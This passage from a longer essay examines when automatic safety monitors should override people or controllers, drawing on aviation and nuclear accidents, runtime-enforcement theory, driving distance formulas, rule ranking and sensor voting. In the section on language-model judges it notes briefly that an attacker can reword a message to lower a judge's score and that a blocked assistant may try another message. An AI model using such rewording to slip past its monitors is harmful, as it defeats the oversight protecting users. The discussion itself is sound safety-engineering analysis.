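Pilots also receive instructions from people and machines outside the flight controls, and these can conflict. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio to send the crews in opposite directions.

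An air traffic controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed late that a Tupolev and a freighter were on a collision course, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend. The freighter's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

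The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS, and he gave the Tupolev crew the wrong direction to the other aircraft. TCAS had more recent data on the distance between the two aircraft and a plan that both could follow, but the plan depended on both crews obeying. A crew that ignores TCAS loses its own protection and can turn the other crew's correct response into a collision course.

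The German investigators blamed the crew's decision to follow the controller, along with the controller's late action. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known, because seventeen months earlier a controller's mistake over Japan had sent two airliners with 677 people aboard into a similar conflict. The pilots avoided a collision only by seeing each other.

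In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The rule drawn from Überlingen ranks TCAS only above a controller on the ground who has older information, and for less than a minute at a time. The pilots still fly the aircraft and may refuse an instruction they can see is dangerous, such as one to descend into a mountain. Überlingen is often cited as proof of a broader principle, that the machine should outrank the person, but the rule does not go that far.

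### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a stronger argument against human overrides. On 28 March 1979, the reactor shut down automatically after its normal water supply failed, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant began to escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

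About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw a gauge that seemed to show too much water, and their training had taught them never to let the system fill completely. Within about two and a half minutes, they had shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

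The operators believed that the pumps were creating a danger; they were not trading safety for electricity. They trusted one gauge over signs that the reactor was losing coolant, including its falling pressure. A rule letting people override a monitor only for safety reasons would not have stopped them.

Within days, US regulators restricted the override by telling similar plants to leave the emergency pumps running until measurements met set conditions. Under one option, operators could stop the pumps after at least 20 minutes if the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 degrees Celsius) below its boiling point. If the coolant then came too close to boiling, they had to restart the pumps. Operators could still stop the pumps, but only with evidence that would have exposed the mistake at Three Mile Island.

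At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators were trying to complete a delayed test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system, and they blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the test began, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. This case is closer to what supporters of final authority fear, because the operators disabled protection to finish a task.

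However, Chernobyl is weaker evidence than it first appears. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group mostly blamed the operators in 1986, but in 1992 it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It found that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the accident and that the plant's procedures allowed the operators to block the turbine signal. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the reaction in part of the core because of a design flaw. An automatic shutdown half a minute earlier might have had the same effect.

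### When a person is right to interrupt

The Lufthansa pilots and the operators at Three Mile Island both rejected a safety system because they thought it was making things worse. The pilots were right, and they had better evidence. Their aircraft had been climbing normally, and nothing else suggested a stall when the nose dropped. They tested their judgement by holding the nose up by hand, and the aircraft kept flying, so they had time to ask for advice before disabling anything. The operators also had plenty of time, but they did not compare the gauge they trusted with the readings that contradicted it.

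A person has the strongest case for overriding a safety monitor when they can see something the monitor can't and can check it before the danger becomes irreversible. A pilot who sees a tanker beside the wing meets this test, but a controller with an older radar picture doesn't, nor does an operator who has only one misleading gauge. Sincerity and seniority don't strengthen the case, since most of the people who made the worst decisions in these cases believed they were acting safely.

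The time available also determines who can usefully hold the power to interrupt. In the World Economic Forum article *AI in aviation* (2026), which discusses air taxis, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong points out that someone can be officially in charge of a decision and still have too little time, knowledge or control to change it. A remote supervisor who gets 1.5 seconds to veto a recovery is in that position. Yi proposes that regulators sort decisions into those that software may take alone, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that software may take immediately and people review afterwards. Auto GCAS already resembles the emergency category, because it acts without human confirmation and records data on each recovery.

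How long an override lasts also matters. Interrupting a single Auto GCAS recovery leaves the system ready for the next danger, but switching it off removes protection until somebody remembers to turn it back on. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept the emergency flow low for much of the time the core was losing water. Designers could allow interrupts but still make the off switch harder to use, or have protection return automatically after a set time.

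When software is the primary controller, a person can be the backup. Castrejon describes two aircraft at the US Air Force's test pilot school, a Learjet and the X-62A, that carry experimental flying software. A monitor keeps the software within a range of flight smaller than the aircraft's real limits and hands control to a human pilot if the software leaves that range. The software can't override the monitor. This works because the smaller range leaves the pilot room to recover. It would fail if the monitor waited until the last 1.5 seconds, as Auto GCAS does.

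### Smaller interventions for racing drivers

Another way to limit a monitor's authority is to restrict how much it changes each command. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested this on people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator. Racing is a hard case because drivers go fast by staying close to the car's limits, and a monitor that kept them well away from those limits would spoil the race.

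The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the smallest safety margin the car would reach if it took a particular action and then drove as safely as possible. The margin becomes negative when the car leaves the track or touches another vehicle. The conventional filter in their comparison works like a simplex switch, so on a hairpin bend the driver may feel nothing until the car suddenly brakes and steers by itself.

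The new filter instead uses a step-by-step version of the control barrier condition:

next margin ≥ (1 − α) × current margin

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2 and a margin of 2 metres, for example, an action may reduce the margin to 1.6 metres but no further. If the driver's steering and braking would reduce it to 1 metre, the filter looks for the closest combination that keeps it at 1.6. It doesn't need equations for how the car moves, because the network learned the margins from experience in the simulator.

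In the study, 83 participants drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Oh and colleagues recorded their driving and asked how they perceived the assistance, comparing the new filter with both unassisted driving and a conventional filter. The new filter made driving significantly safer and more satisfying than it was without assistance, and did not reduce drivers' comfort or sense of control. It also improved comfort, satisfaction and the sense of control compared with the conventional filter, and was at least as good at preventing failures.

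These results suggest that people resent overrides partly because they are abrupt. They also weaken the assumption that respecting the driver makes a monitor less safe. But a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so drivers on a real track might accept rougher interventions or want earlier ones. The filter also relies on a learned estimate of the margin, which lacks the proof that supports a verified backup controller. Because the filter still controls which commands reach the car, the study is better evidence for gentler interventions than for letting drivers switch them off.

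## Can a constraint violation be defined precisely enough?

To override a controller for breaking a limit, a monitor needs a test that separates violations from acceptable behaviour. For the car heading towards a wall, the test was a single inequality. Most limits people want a machine to respect are harder to define, and a monitor cannot enforce some of them however clearly they are defined.

### What a monitor can enforce

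In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information beyond that next step. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, even when they don't involve physical danger.

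A monitor can detect a violation of "never collide" because once the car collides, it has broken the rule whatever it does next. But a monitor can never declare a violation of "eventually arrive", since even a car that has been circling for hours might still arrive.

Limits on probability don't qualify either. The delivery vehicle in the earlier example had a limit of three collisions per million trips. Whether it keeps to that limit depends on all the trips it might make, but an onboard monitor observes only one. Schneider makes a similar point about information leaks. Whether a program reveals a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, which no single run can show. A monitor can enforce a substitute, such as a maximum estimated risk for each manoeuvre, but this brings back the problem of risks that add up.

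Adding a deadline to "eventually arrive" gives it a definite moment of violation, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the car. "Arrive within 30 minutes" is still violated when the half hour runs out. Schneider noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built a general theory around it by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of the paper's examples, a system must refuse logins for three units of time after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking the login. A monitor can't enforce a rule that the system must deliver every request within three units of time, because the rule is broken by time passing, which the monitor can observe but not prevent.

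On a real road, "never collide" has the same weakness. A monitor can prevent its own car from accelerating, but it can only observe the lorry behind. If the lorry hits the car at a red light, the monitor may have had no command available that would have prevented the collision. An enforceable rule therefore has to cover the car's own actions.

### Monitors that edit commands

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. It proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, by holding actions back until the outcome is clear. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the monitor can intercept a payment, let the program continue as if it had gone through, and release the payment when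 the confirmation arrives.

This works only if nothing outside needs to receive the action while the monitor holds it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Most commands to a moving machine have the same problem. For example, a monitor can't hold back a braking command until it has data on the next ten seconds.

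*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) therefore sets stricter terms for programs that interact continuously with their surroundings. The monitor may not halt the program or delay its output. It must replace a bad command at once and leave every acceptable command unchanged. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. It shows that a rule is enforceable only if the monitor has a corrective action available in every state that does not yet violate the rule. "Don't touch the wall" fails this test because a car can be too close to stop before it has touched the wall, so the rule has to describe the safe set instead.

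Sarwar and colleagues simulated a faulty cruise control on a car that had to stay more than 10 metres behind another. The car started 95 metres back at 10 metres per second, and the car in front drove at a steady 13.9 metres per second. Without a monitor, the controller kept accelerating until the car broke the distance limit. The monitor delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, blocked a later one, and inserted two commands of its own between the controller's once-a-second commands. The car then stayed more than 10 metres behind.

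Nobody has found a similar shortcut for goals. The monitor in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) covers only safety properties, because guaranteeing that a machine reaches its goal appears to be essentially the same problem as designing the whole controller. A monitor that also guaranteed goals would lose the simplicity that makes it trustworthy.

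A monitor can therefore guarantee only that certain bad things don't happen, and a parked car satisfies most such guarantees. Schneider observes that forbidding more behaviour never breaks a safety property, even if everything is forbidden. So the formal definition doesn't discourage designers from making a rule too strict. That pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as from pilots who switch the system off.

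### How far behind is far enough?

The car in front never brakes in the cruise-control example. If it might, the monitor needs to know how hard.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of formulas for driving without causing a collision. It accepts that other drivers may still hit a car that follows the rules. Its best-known formula gives the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

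d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at rate c, the hardest braking anyone should expect. The following car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time, ρ, and then brakes at rate b or harder.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and c is 8. During the response time, the following car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 40.4 metres.

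| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Following car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |

The same 30-metre gap is therefore a serious violation if b, the following car's assumed braking rate, is 4 m/s² and comfortably safe if it is 6 m/s². Better measurement would not settle which figure to use, because many cars can brake harder than 6 m/s² on a dry road, and b is closer to a commitment about how hard the car will brake when it has to. A higher figure permits shorter gaps but means rougher stops and less warning for the driver behind. Choosing b thus settles part of the trade-off between safety and performance within the definition of a violation, where it is easy to overlook.

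The value of c is different because it describes someone else's car. The engineering body IEEE has a standard for assumptions of this type, IEEE 2846. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem with the question of whether a driver should allow for a pedestrian beside the road suddenly jumping sideways into the car's path. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared could stop within 5 metres only if it were travelling at about 19 km/h or less. To allow for such a jump, it would have to slow to that speed near almost everyone on the pavement.

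Under IEEE 2846, developers instead consider what is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include in a set of common scenarios. A 2025 IEEE amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. A companion IEEE document (2024) describes ways to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops, and check them against the model's output.

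Two developers could follow this guidance and still choose different values, so the same gap could count as a violation for one car and not for another. But the assumptions would be explicit, so after a crash investigators could check whether the car broke its own rule or the rule's assumptions were inadequate. That is hard to do when the assumptions exist only in a trained network.

### When every option breaks a rule

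Suppose a parked van blocks a car's lane, and a solid white line separates the car from an empty oncoming lane. If the monitor requires a metre of clearance from parked vehicles and forbids crossing solid lines, the car will wait until the van moves.

The law usually handles such cases with exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Engineers can copy exceptions into a monitor one by one, but the list grows quickly and the exceptions can also conflict.

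Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed ranking the rules instead, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero for full compliance. When the rules have a strict order, the planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next only to break ties. Designers can also leave some pairs of rules unranked, for instance where neither law nor custom establishes which matters more.

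Tumova and colleagues developed least-violation planning in a 2013 paper on control with safety rules. It searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules as little as possible when no trajectory can satisfy them all. A planner might measure a violation by how long it lasts. In the table, the rules run from most important on the left to least important on the right, and each figure shows how badly an option breaks a rule.

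| Option | Keep 1 m from the van | Wait no more than 20 s | Don't cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | Grows without limit | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m too close | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line briefly | 0 | 0 | 3 s |
| Cross early and return late | 0 | 0 | 8 s |

The planner crosses the line briefly. It rejects squeezing past because of the first rule, waiting because of the second, and the longer crossing because of the third.

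The rule about waiting is a performance objective. Without it, the car would never cross the line, and if it outranked the clearance rule, the car might squeeze past the van when oncoming traffic kept it from crossing the line. A rulebook can therefore generally put safety above performance and still contain safety rules, such as the one about solid lines, that the car may break after a 20-second delay. This seems right to most drivers, but it means that "safety first" is too vague to serve as a specification.

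Like any absolute priority, strict ranking also lets a tiny gain on a higher-ranked rule outweigh any loss on a lower-ranked one. Gaining the last centimetre of clearance, for example, would justify ten more seconds in the oncoming lane. Designers can reduce the problem by treating small violations as equal, but they must then decide what counts as small.

Ranked rules are hard for a separate monitor to enforce. A simple monitor tests one command and accepts or rejects it. To check whether a violation is the least bad option, it would have to generate and compare alternatives as a planner does, which would make it much harder to verify. One way to avoid this is to give the monitor only the few highest-ranked rules, such as keeping a safe distance, and leave the rest to the planner. The top rules can still conflict, but less often than the full set.

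### Spills, rough handling and bad advice

It is easy to see that a robot has spilled a bag of sweets, but a formula defining the spill would have to track every sweet. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy instead trained a model to compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how the robot's actions would change those numbers. They then trained a classifier on examples to identify which lists corresponded to a failure. They used the classifier to approximate the reachability calculation that engineers use for collisions, and built a filter that steers the robot away from failures before they become unavoidable. They tested the filter on a real robot arm that could spill the contents of an open bag, both when learned policies controlled the arm and when people did.

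The filter uses the classifier's learned definition of a spill, so no one has to define it in words. But an unusual bag or an odd camera angle can then change what counts as a violation. Any guarantee from the reachability calculation also depends on the learned model.

Language models can keep the rules readable. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), Brunke and colleagues used a language model to infer which conditions in a mapped scene were unsafe, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. Their system turned these conditions into geometric limits, which a safety filter then enforced with control barrier functions. A person can read a rule like "no water above the laptop" and correct it, which is impossible with a boundary between lists of numbers. However, the filter does not protect against hazards that the language model leaves out.

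Schneider described the same difficulty for ordinary software. A rule that a program must not send messages after reading a certain file works only if the rule's writers have found every way of sending a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

Rough handling can be partly measured. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) gives force and pressure limits for contact between industrial robots and 29 areas of the body, such as 65 newtons of sustained force on the face and 140 on the hand. A monitor can enforce these limits exactly. But they come from tests on healthy adults, so a robot that helps a frail patient out of bed could stay within every limit and still hurt them. The patient might also find the robot's movements frightening or undignified, which a force sensor can't measure.

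In conversation, a harmless sentence can lead to harm several steps later. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child asking a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to get a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. A monitor that checked each sentence for dangerous content would not flag this advice. They propose a filter that predicts how the person might respond and changes the reply in advance, here by specifying a microwave-safe bowl. They acknowledge that nobody could write out all such constraints by hand.

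Pandya and colleagues built filters on this principle in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) and tested them in simulated driving and online shopping. The filters corrected risky actions instead of refusing to act. The disasters in these tests were collisions and bankruptcies, which are easy to detect in a simulator, so the tests provide more evidence about avoiding a known harm than about recognising an unfamiliar one.

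### Rules that need a judge

The same system can have rules about quantities and rules about meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. Two of its rules are exact. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient per day, and it must send nothing after the user withdraws access. A monitor can enforce the first by keeping a running total and the second by recording the withdrawal. The third rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. To apply it, the monitor needs a judge, such as another language model, to decide whether a message contains personal information.

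A judge of this type makes mistakes, and a stricter threshold blocks more real violations but also more harmless messages. Ray shows that, for any given information, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. Combining several judges can't improve on this limit if they all use the same information. The designers would have to give them new information, such as the recipient's relationship to the user.

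Developers can calibrate the threshold on known violations so that, for example, no more than 5 percent of future ones get through on average. This guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the ones used for calibration. If the judge is poor, the only threshold that meets the target may be one that blocks everything. An attacker can also reword a message so that the judge gives it a lower score. Tests on recorded messages may not predict how the monitor will perform in use, because an assistant that can't send one message may try another.

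The case for final authority is therefore much stronger for the daily transfer limit than for the rule on personal information, though both apply to the same assistant. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers criteria for telling such rules apart. A rule suits a runtime monitor if the monitor can observe what matters before the action, the rule is clear-cut, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, and mistakes are hard to undo. For software that buys supplies, "only approved vendors" and "a person must approve purchases above €5,000" score highly. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, and Koch would handle it through design, audits and human review. Koch has not yet tested the criteria on working systems, but they agree well with the theory of enforcement.

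### Limits at the wrong level

A rule can be precise and enforceable but check the wrong thing. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas, and reach a destination on limited fuel. They introduced faults into the commands that set each car's route. A faulty command could make a car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area without bringing it near another vehicle.

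They ran each monitor in 108 simulations. The table gives the share of missions that succeeded, the share in which the monitor detected a threat to the mission, and the share in which the car entered a restricted area.

| Monitor | Success | Detection | Restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
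| Driving and mission rules, predicted ahead | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The simplex monitor enforced driving safety limits that were unrelated to these faults. Checking the mission rules only in the current state caught many of the problems too late to fix them. Success rose only when the monitor predicted whether a command would leave the rest of the mission achievable. The success rate was 0.52 with one step of prediction and 0.72 with four. In a smaller test with a learned driving controller, adding the predictive monitor raised success from 0.28 to 0.75.

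All 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed happened after the monitor had switched to its fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane. In 24 of them, the car broke an ordinary driving-safety limit. The fallback was often too weak to rescue the mission, as Abate and colleagues' argument would suggest, because finishing a mission takes most of a full controller's abilities. In tests without faults, the monitor also rejected up to 11 percent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

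These results are good evidence that a monitor misses what its rules leave out, at least in simulation with faults chosen to show it. They are weaker evidence that monitors should enforce mission requirements. Entering a restricted area may be dangerous, but running out of fuel or missing a checkpoint is often just poor performance. If the monitor enforces both, its designers must again decide whether safety should outrank performance, this time within the monitor.

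### Flawed requirements, correctly enforced

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that this problem is much more common than engineers assume. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes many accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified. By her account, serious accidents involving software nearly always come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which led the software to shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore that signal.

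A safety interlock can fail in the same way. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Deploying the engines' thrust reversers in flight can be catastrophic, so the software allowed them only when the aircraft was on the ground, defined as having weight on both main landing gear legs. The pilots had banked slightly to allow for a crosswind, and the second leg touched down about nine seconds after the first. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. It had also landed fast and with a tailwind, so the interlock was only part of the cause. But the software enforced its rule exactly, so proving the code correct would not have revealed that the rule was wrong.

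The difficulty of defining a violation precisely is a serious objection to giving monitors final authority, because the argument for that authority depends heavily on verification. Engineers can prove that a monitor enforces a requirement, but the proof doesn't show that the requirement is correct. The more authority the monitor has, the more harm a mistake in the requirement can do.

Leveson's answer is a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including people. For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to provide it, to provide it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these,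 including causes that don't involve anything breaking. This analysis produces the limits that a monitor should enforce.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) applied the method to a warehouse robot that carries goods at up to 2 metres per second. The existing design could only run normally or make an emergency stop. The analysis produced graduated limits, including a maximum of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Negri also counted an unnecessary stop as an unsafe action, because a robot that can't move causes losses too.

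Several of the scenarios involve no broken parts. In one, a warehouse runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20, and the response delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot travels an extra 32 centimetres during the added delay, so a stopping distance calculated for the smaller fleet is no longer safe. In another, new lighting reduces the accuracy of the robot's perception from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months. An engineer who checked each component for faults could easily miss both problems. Negri's proposed supervisor would watch for such changes and slow the robots before the changes became dangerous.

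STPA gives analysts a systematic way to look for missing requirements, but it can't show that they have found them all, because someone still has to think of factors such as the lighting. The Amazon project also had little operational evidence when Negri presented it in March 2026. The analysis and simulations were still under way, and the team had not yet scheduled its first trial, which would run ten robots for 30 days.

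## What overriding costs in performance

Amazon's engineers counted an unnecessary stop by their warehouse robot as an unsafe action. Most designers instead count such a stop as lost performance and weigh it against the accidents the monitor prevents. The loss depends largely on how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and how long the backup controller then runs the machine.

### The elevator door and the fighter jet

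With a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce missed interventions only by accepting more spurious ones. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 metres per second with a half-second delay, has to trigger its brakes 43.3 metres from the wall. Suppose its distance sensor can be off by up to 5 metres either way. To never brake too late, the monitor has to trigger at a reading of 48.3 metres, so it will sometimes brake when the true distance is 53.3 metres. Triggering at a reading of 43.3 metres would annoy fewer drivers with early braking, but the car would sometimes hit the wall.

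The right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that a violation is coming, M the cost of a missed intervention and S the cost of a spurious one, intervening is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × S

or, rearranged, when p is greater than S / (S + M).

Hobbs and colleagues contrast elevator doors with Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system. A door that reopens when nobody is in the way wastes a few seconds, and passengers can nearly always take the stairs, but a door that closes on someone can injure them. If the injury is 100,000 times as bad as the wasted seconds, the door should reopen whenever the chance that someone is in the way exceeds about 1 in 100,000.

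A needless pull-up in a fighter interrupts the mission and may lead pilots to switch the system off, which would allow some crashes it would have prevented. If these harms make a needless pull-up a tenth as bad as a crash, the system should intervene only when the chance of a crash is above 9 percent. Auto GCAS doesn't calculate this probability, but its 1.5-second criterion has much the same effect.

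Real emergencies are also rare, so most interventions can be false alarms even when the monitor is very good. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 50,000 kilometres and its monitor raises a false alarm once every 10,000. Even if the monitor never misses an emergency, five in six of its interventions will be false alarms. A driver going by experience may reasonably conclude that the monitor doesn't work.

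### Measuring interference

Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing monitors by how many times they activate or how many seconds the backup controller is in control. They also suggest measuring how much the monitor changes each command, whether it acts only near the safety limit, and how large a safe set it leaves the primary controller.

These measures can rank the same monitors differently. In the earlier example of a machine approaching an obstacle, the gentler filter began reducing acceleration 1.53 metres away, while the switch braked fully at 0.875 metres. The filter looks worse on time spent intervening but better on the size of the change. Activation counts also depend on the primary controller, so comparing them is fair only if both monitors are paired with the same one.

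The size of the safe set depends on the backup controller, not the primary controller. For example, if a car's backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the safe set covers 79 percent of the states in which the car is within 120 metres of a wall and approaching it at up to 30 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the safe set covers 69 percent. But these percentages weight all states equally, and the difference would hardly affect a car that never exceeds 10 metres per second.

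None of these figures measures the loss itself, such as minutes of delay or tonnes of product. A monitor can also cause delay without activating if people learn to stay well away from its threshold.

### Two out of three sensors

Chemical plants can reduce both kinds of mistake by buying more sensors. A pressure sensor that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high can fail dangerously by sticking at a normal reading, which nobody notices until the next test. It can also fail safely by showing a false high reading, which stops production unnecessarily.

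If a sensor has a dangerous failure rate, λ, of 0.02 a year and is tested every year (T = 1), the chance that it has failed by time t after a test is about λt. This chance rises from zero to 0.02 over the year, so the average chance that the sensor fails when needed is λT/2, or 0.01.

If either of two sensors can trip the shutdown, protection fails only when both have failed. The probability of that is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. If both sensors must agree, one dangerous failure disables the protection, and the average probability is λT. If any two of three sensors can trip the shutdown, protection fails when two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times (λT)²/3, or (λT)².

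For spurious trips, suppose each sensor has 0.05 safe failures a year and technicians repair a failed sensor within 24 hours, or 0.00274 years. One sensor causes 0.05 spurious trips a year, and two cause 0.1 if either can trip the shutdown. If both must agree, the second has to fail during the repair of the first, which gives

2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.00274 = 0.000014 a year

With three sensors, any of the three can fail first and either of the others second, so the multiplier is 6 instead of 2.

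The last column of the table adds invented costs of $100 million for an accident and $500,000 for a spurious trip, on the assumption that the pressure really does get too high once in ten years.

| Sensors needed to trip | Chance of failing on demand | Average time between spurious trips | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 20 years | $125,000 |
| Either of two | 0.00013 | 10 years | $51,000 |
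| Both of two | 0.02 | 73,000 years | $200,000 |
| Any two of three | 0.0004 | 24,000 years | $4,000 |

Either-of-two protection is the safest, but two-of-three is nearly as safe and has about 2,400 times fewer spurious trips. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, grades protection in bands a factor of ten wide. The sensors in both arrangements fall in the same band, so a plant gains no higher grade by accepting the extra trips. Technicians can also test one of three sensors while the other two keep protecting the plant. This explains why two-of-three voting is so common.

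The long intervals depend on quick repairs. If nobody noticed the first false reading until the yearly test, the two-of-three arrangement would trip spuriously about once in 145 years. The figures also exclude shared causes, such as a technician miscalibrating all three sensors, which in practice make both kinds of failure much more frequent.

### Stopping a train short, but not too short

Railways can't solve the problem by voting among redundant systems, because the main uncertainty is how well the train will brake. Positive train control applies the brakes if a train is about to pass a stop signal or exceed a speed limit. US law has required it on about 57,500 miles of track since the end of 2020. The NTSB has counted 154 accidents over half a century that positive train control could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

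The stopping distance of a freight train varies with its load, the gradient and the condition of its brakes, and the system has only rough estimates of these. US developers have generally aimed for an enforced stop to end short of the limit at least 99.5 percent of the time. Suppose trains of a certain type need 1,500 metres to stop on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the system has to start braking 1,758 metres before the limit to meet the target, so the average train stops 258 metres short. The rear of a long train may then block a junction, and the driver has to recharge the brakes and move forward slowly.

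The required margin grows with the required confidence. The European Train Control System lets each country choose how sure it must be that a train's emergency brakes will reach the assumed deceleration on dry rails, from 50 percent to 99.9999999 percent. At the highest setting, the margin in this example would be 600 metres. Nobody has enough data to know whether a normal distribution still fits at that extreme, so some of the extra 342 metres may add very little safety.

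Research for the Federal Railroad Administration found that early US enforcement software was too conservative and interfered with normal operations. The system braked for drivers who knew how to stop at a signal. Drivers can avoid this by braking earlier on every approach, but the resulting delay would not appear in a count of activations.

The researchers developed software that measures how well each train brakes during its journey and adjusts the prediction accordingly. If this halved the standard deviation in the example, the margin would fall from 258 to 129 metres with the same chance of overrunning. Better information is therefore one of the few ways to reduce the performance lost to a monitor without weakening its protection.

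### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide far more field evidence. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle in front by 49.1 percent, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3 percent. The reduction in all such crashes rose from 44 percent for older systems to 53 percent for newer ones. Pedestrian braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5 percent.

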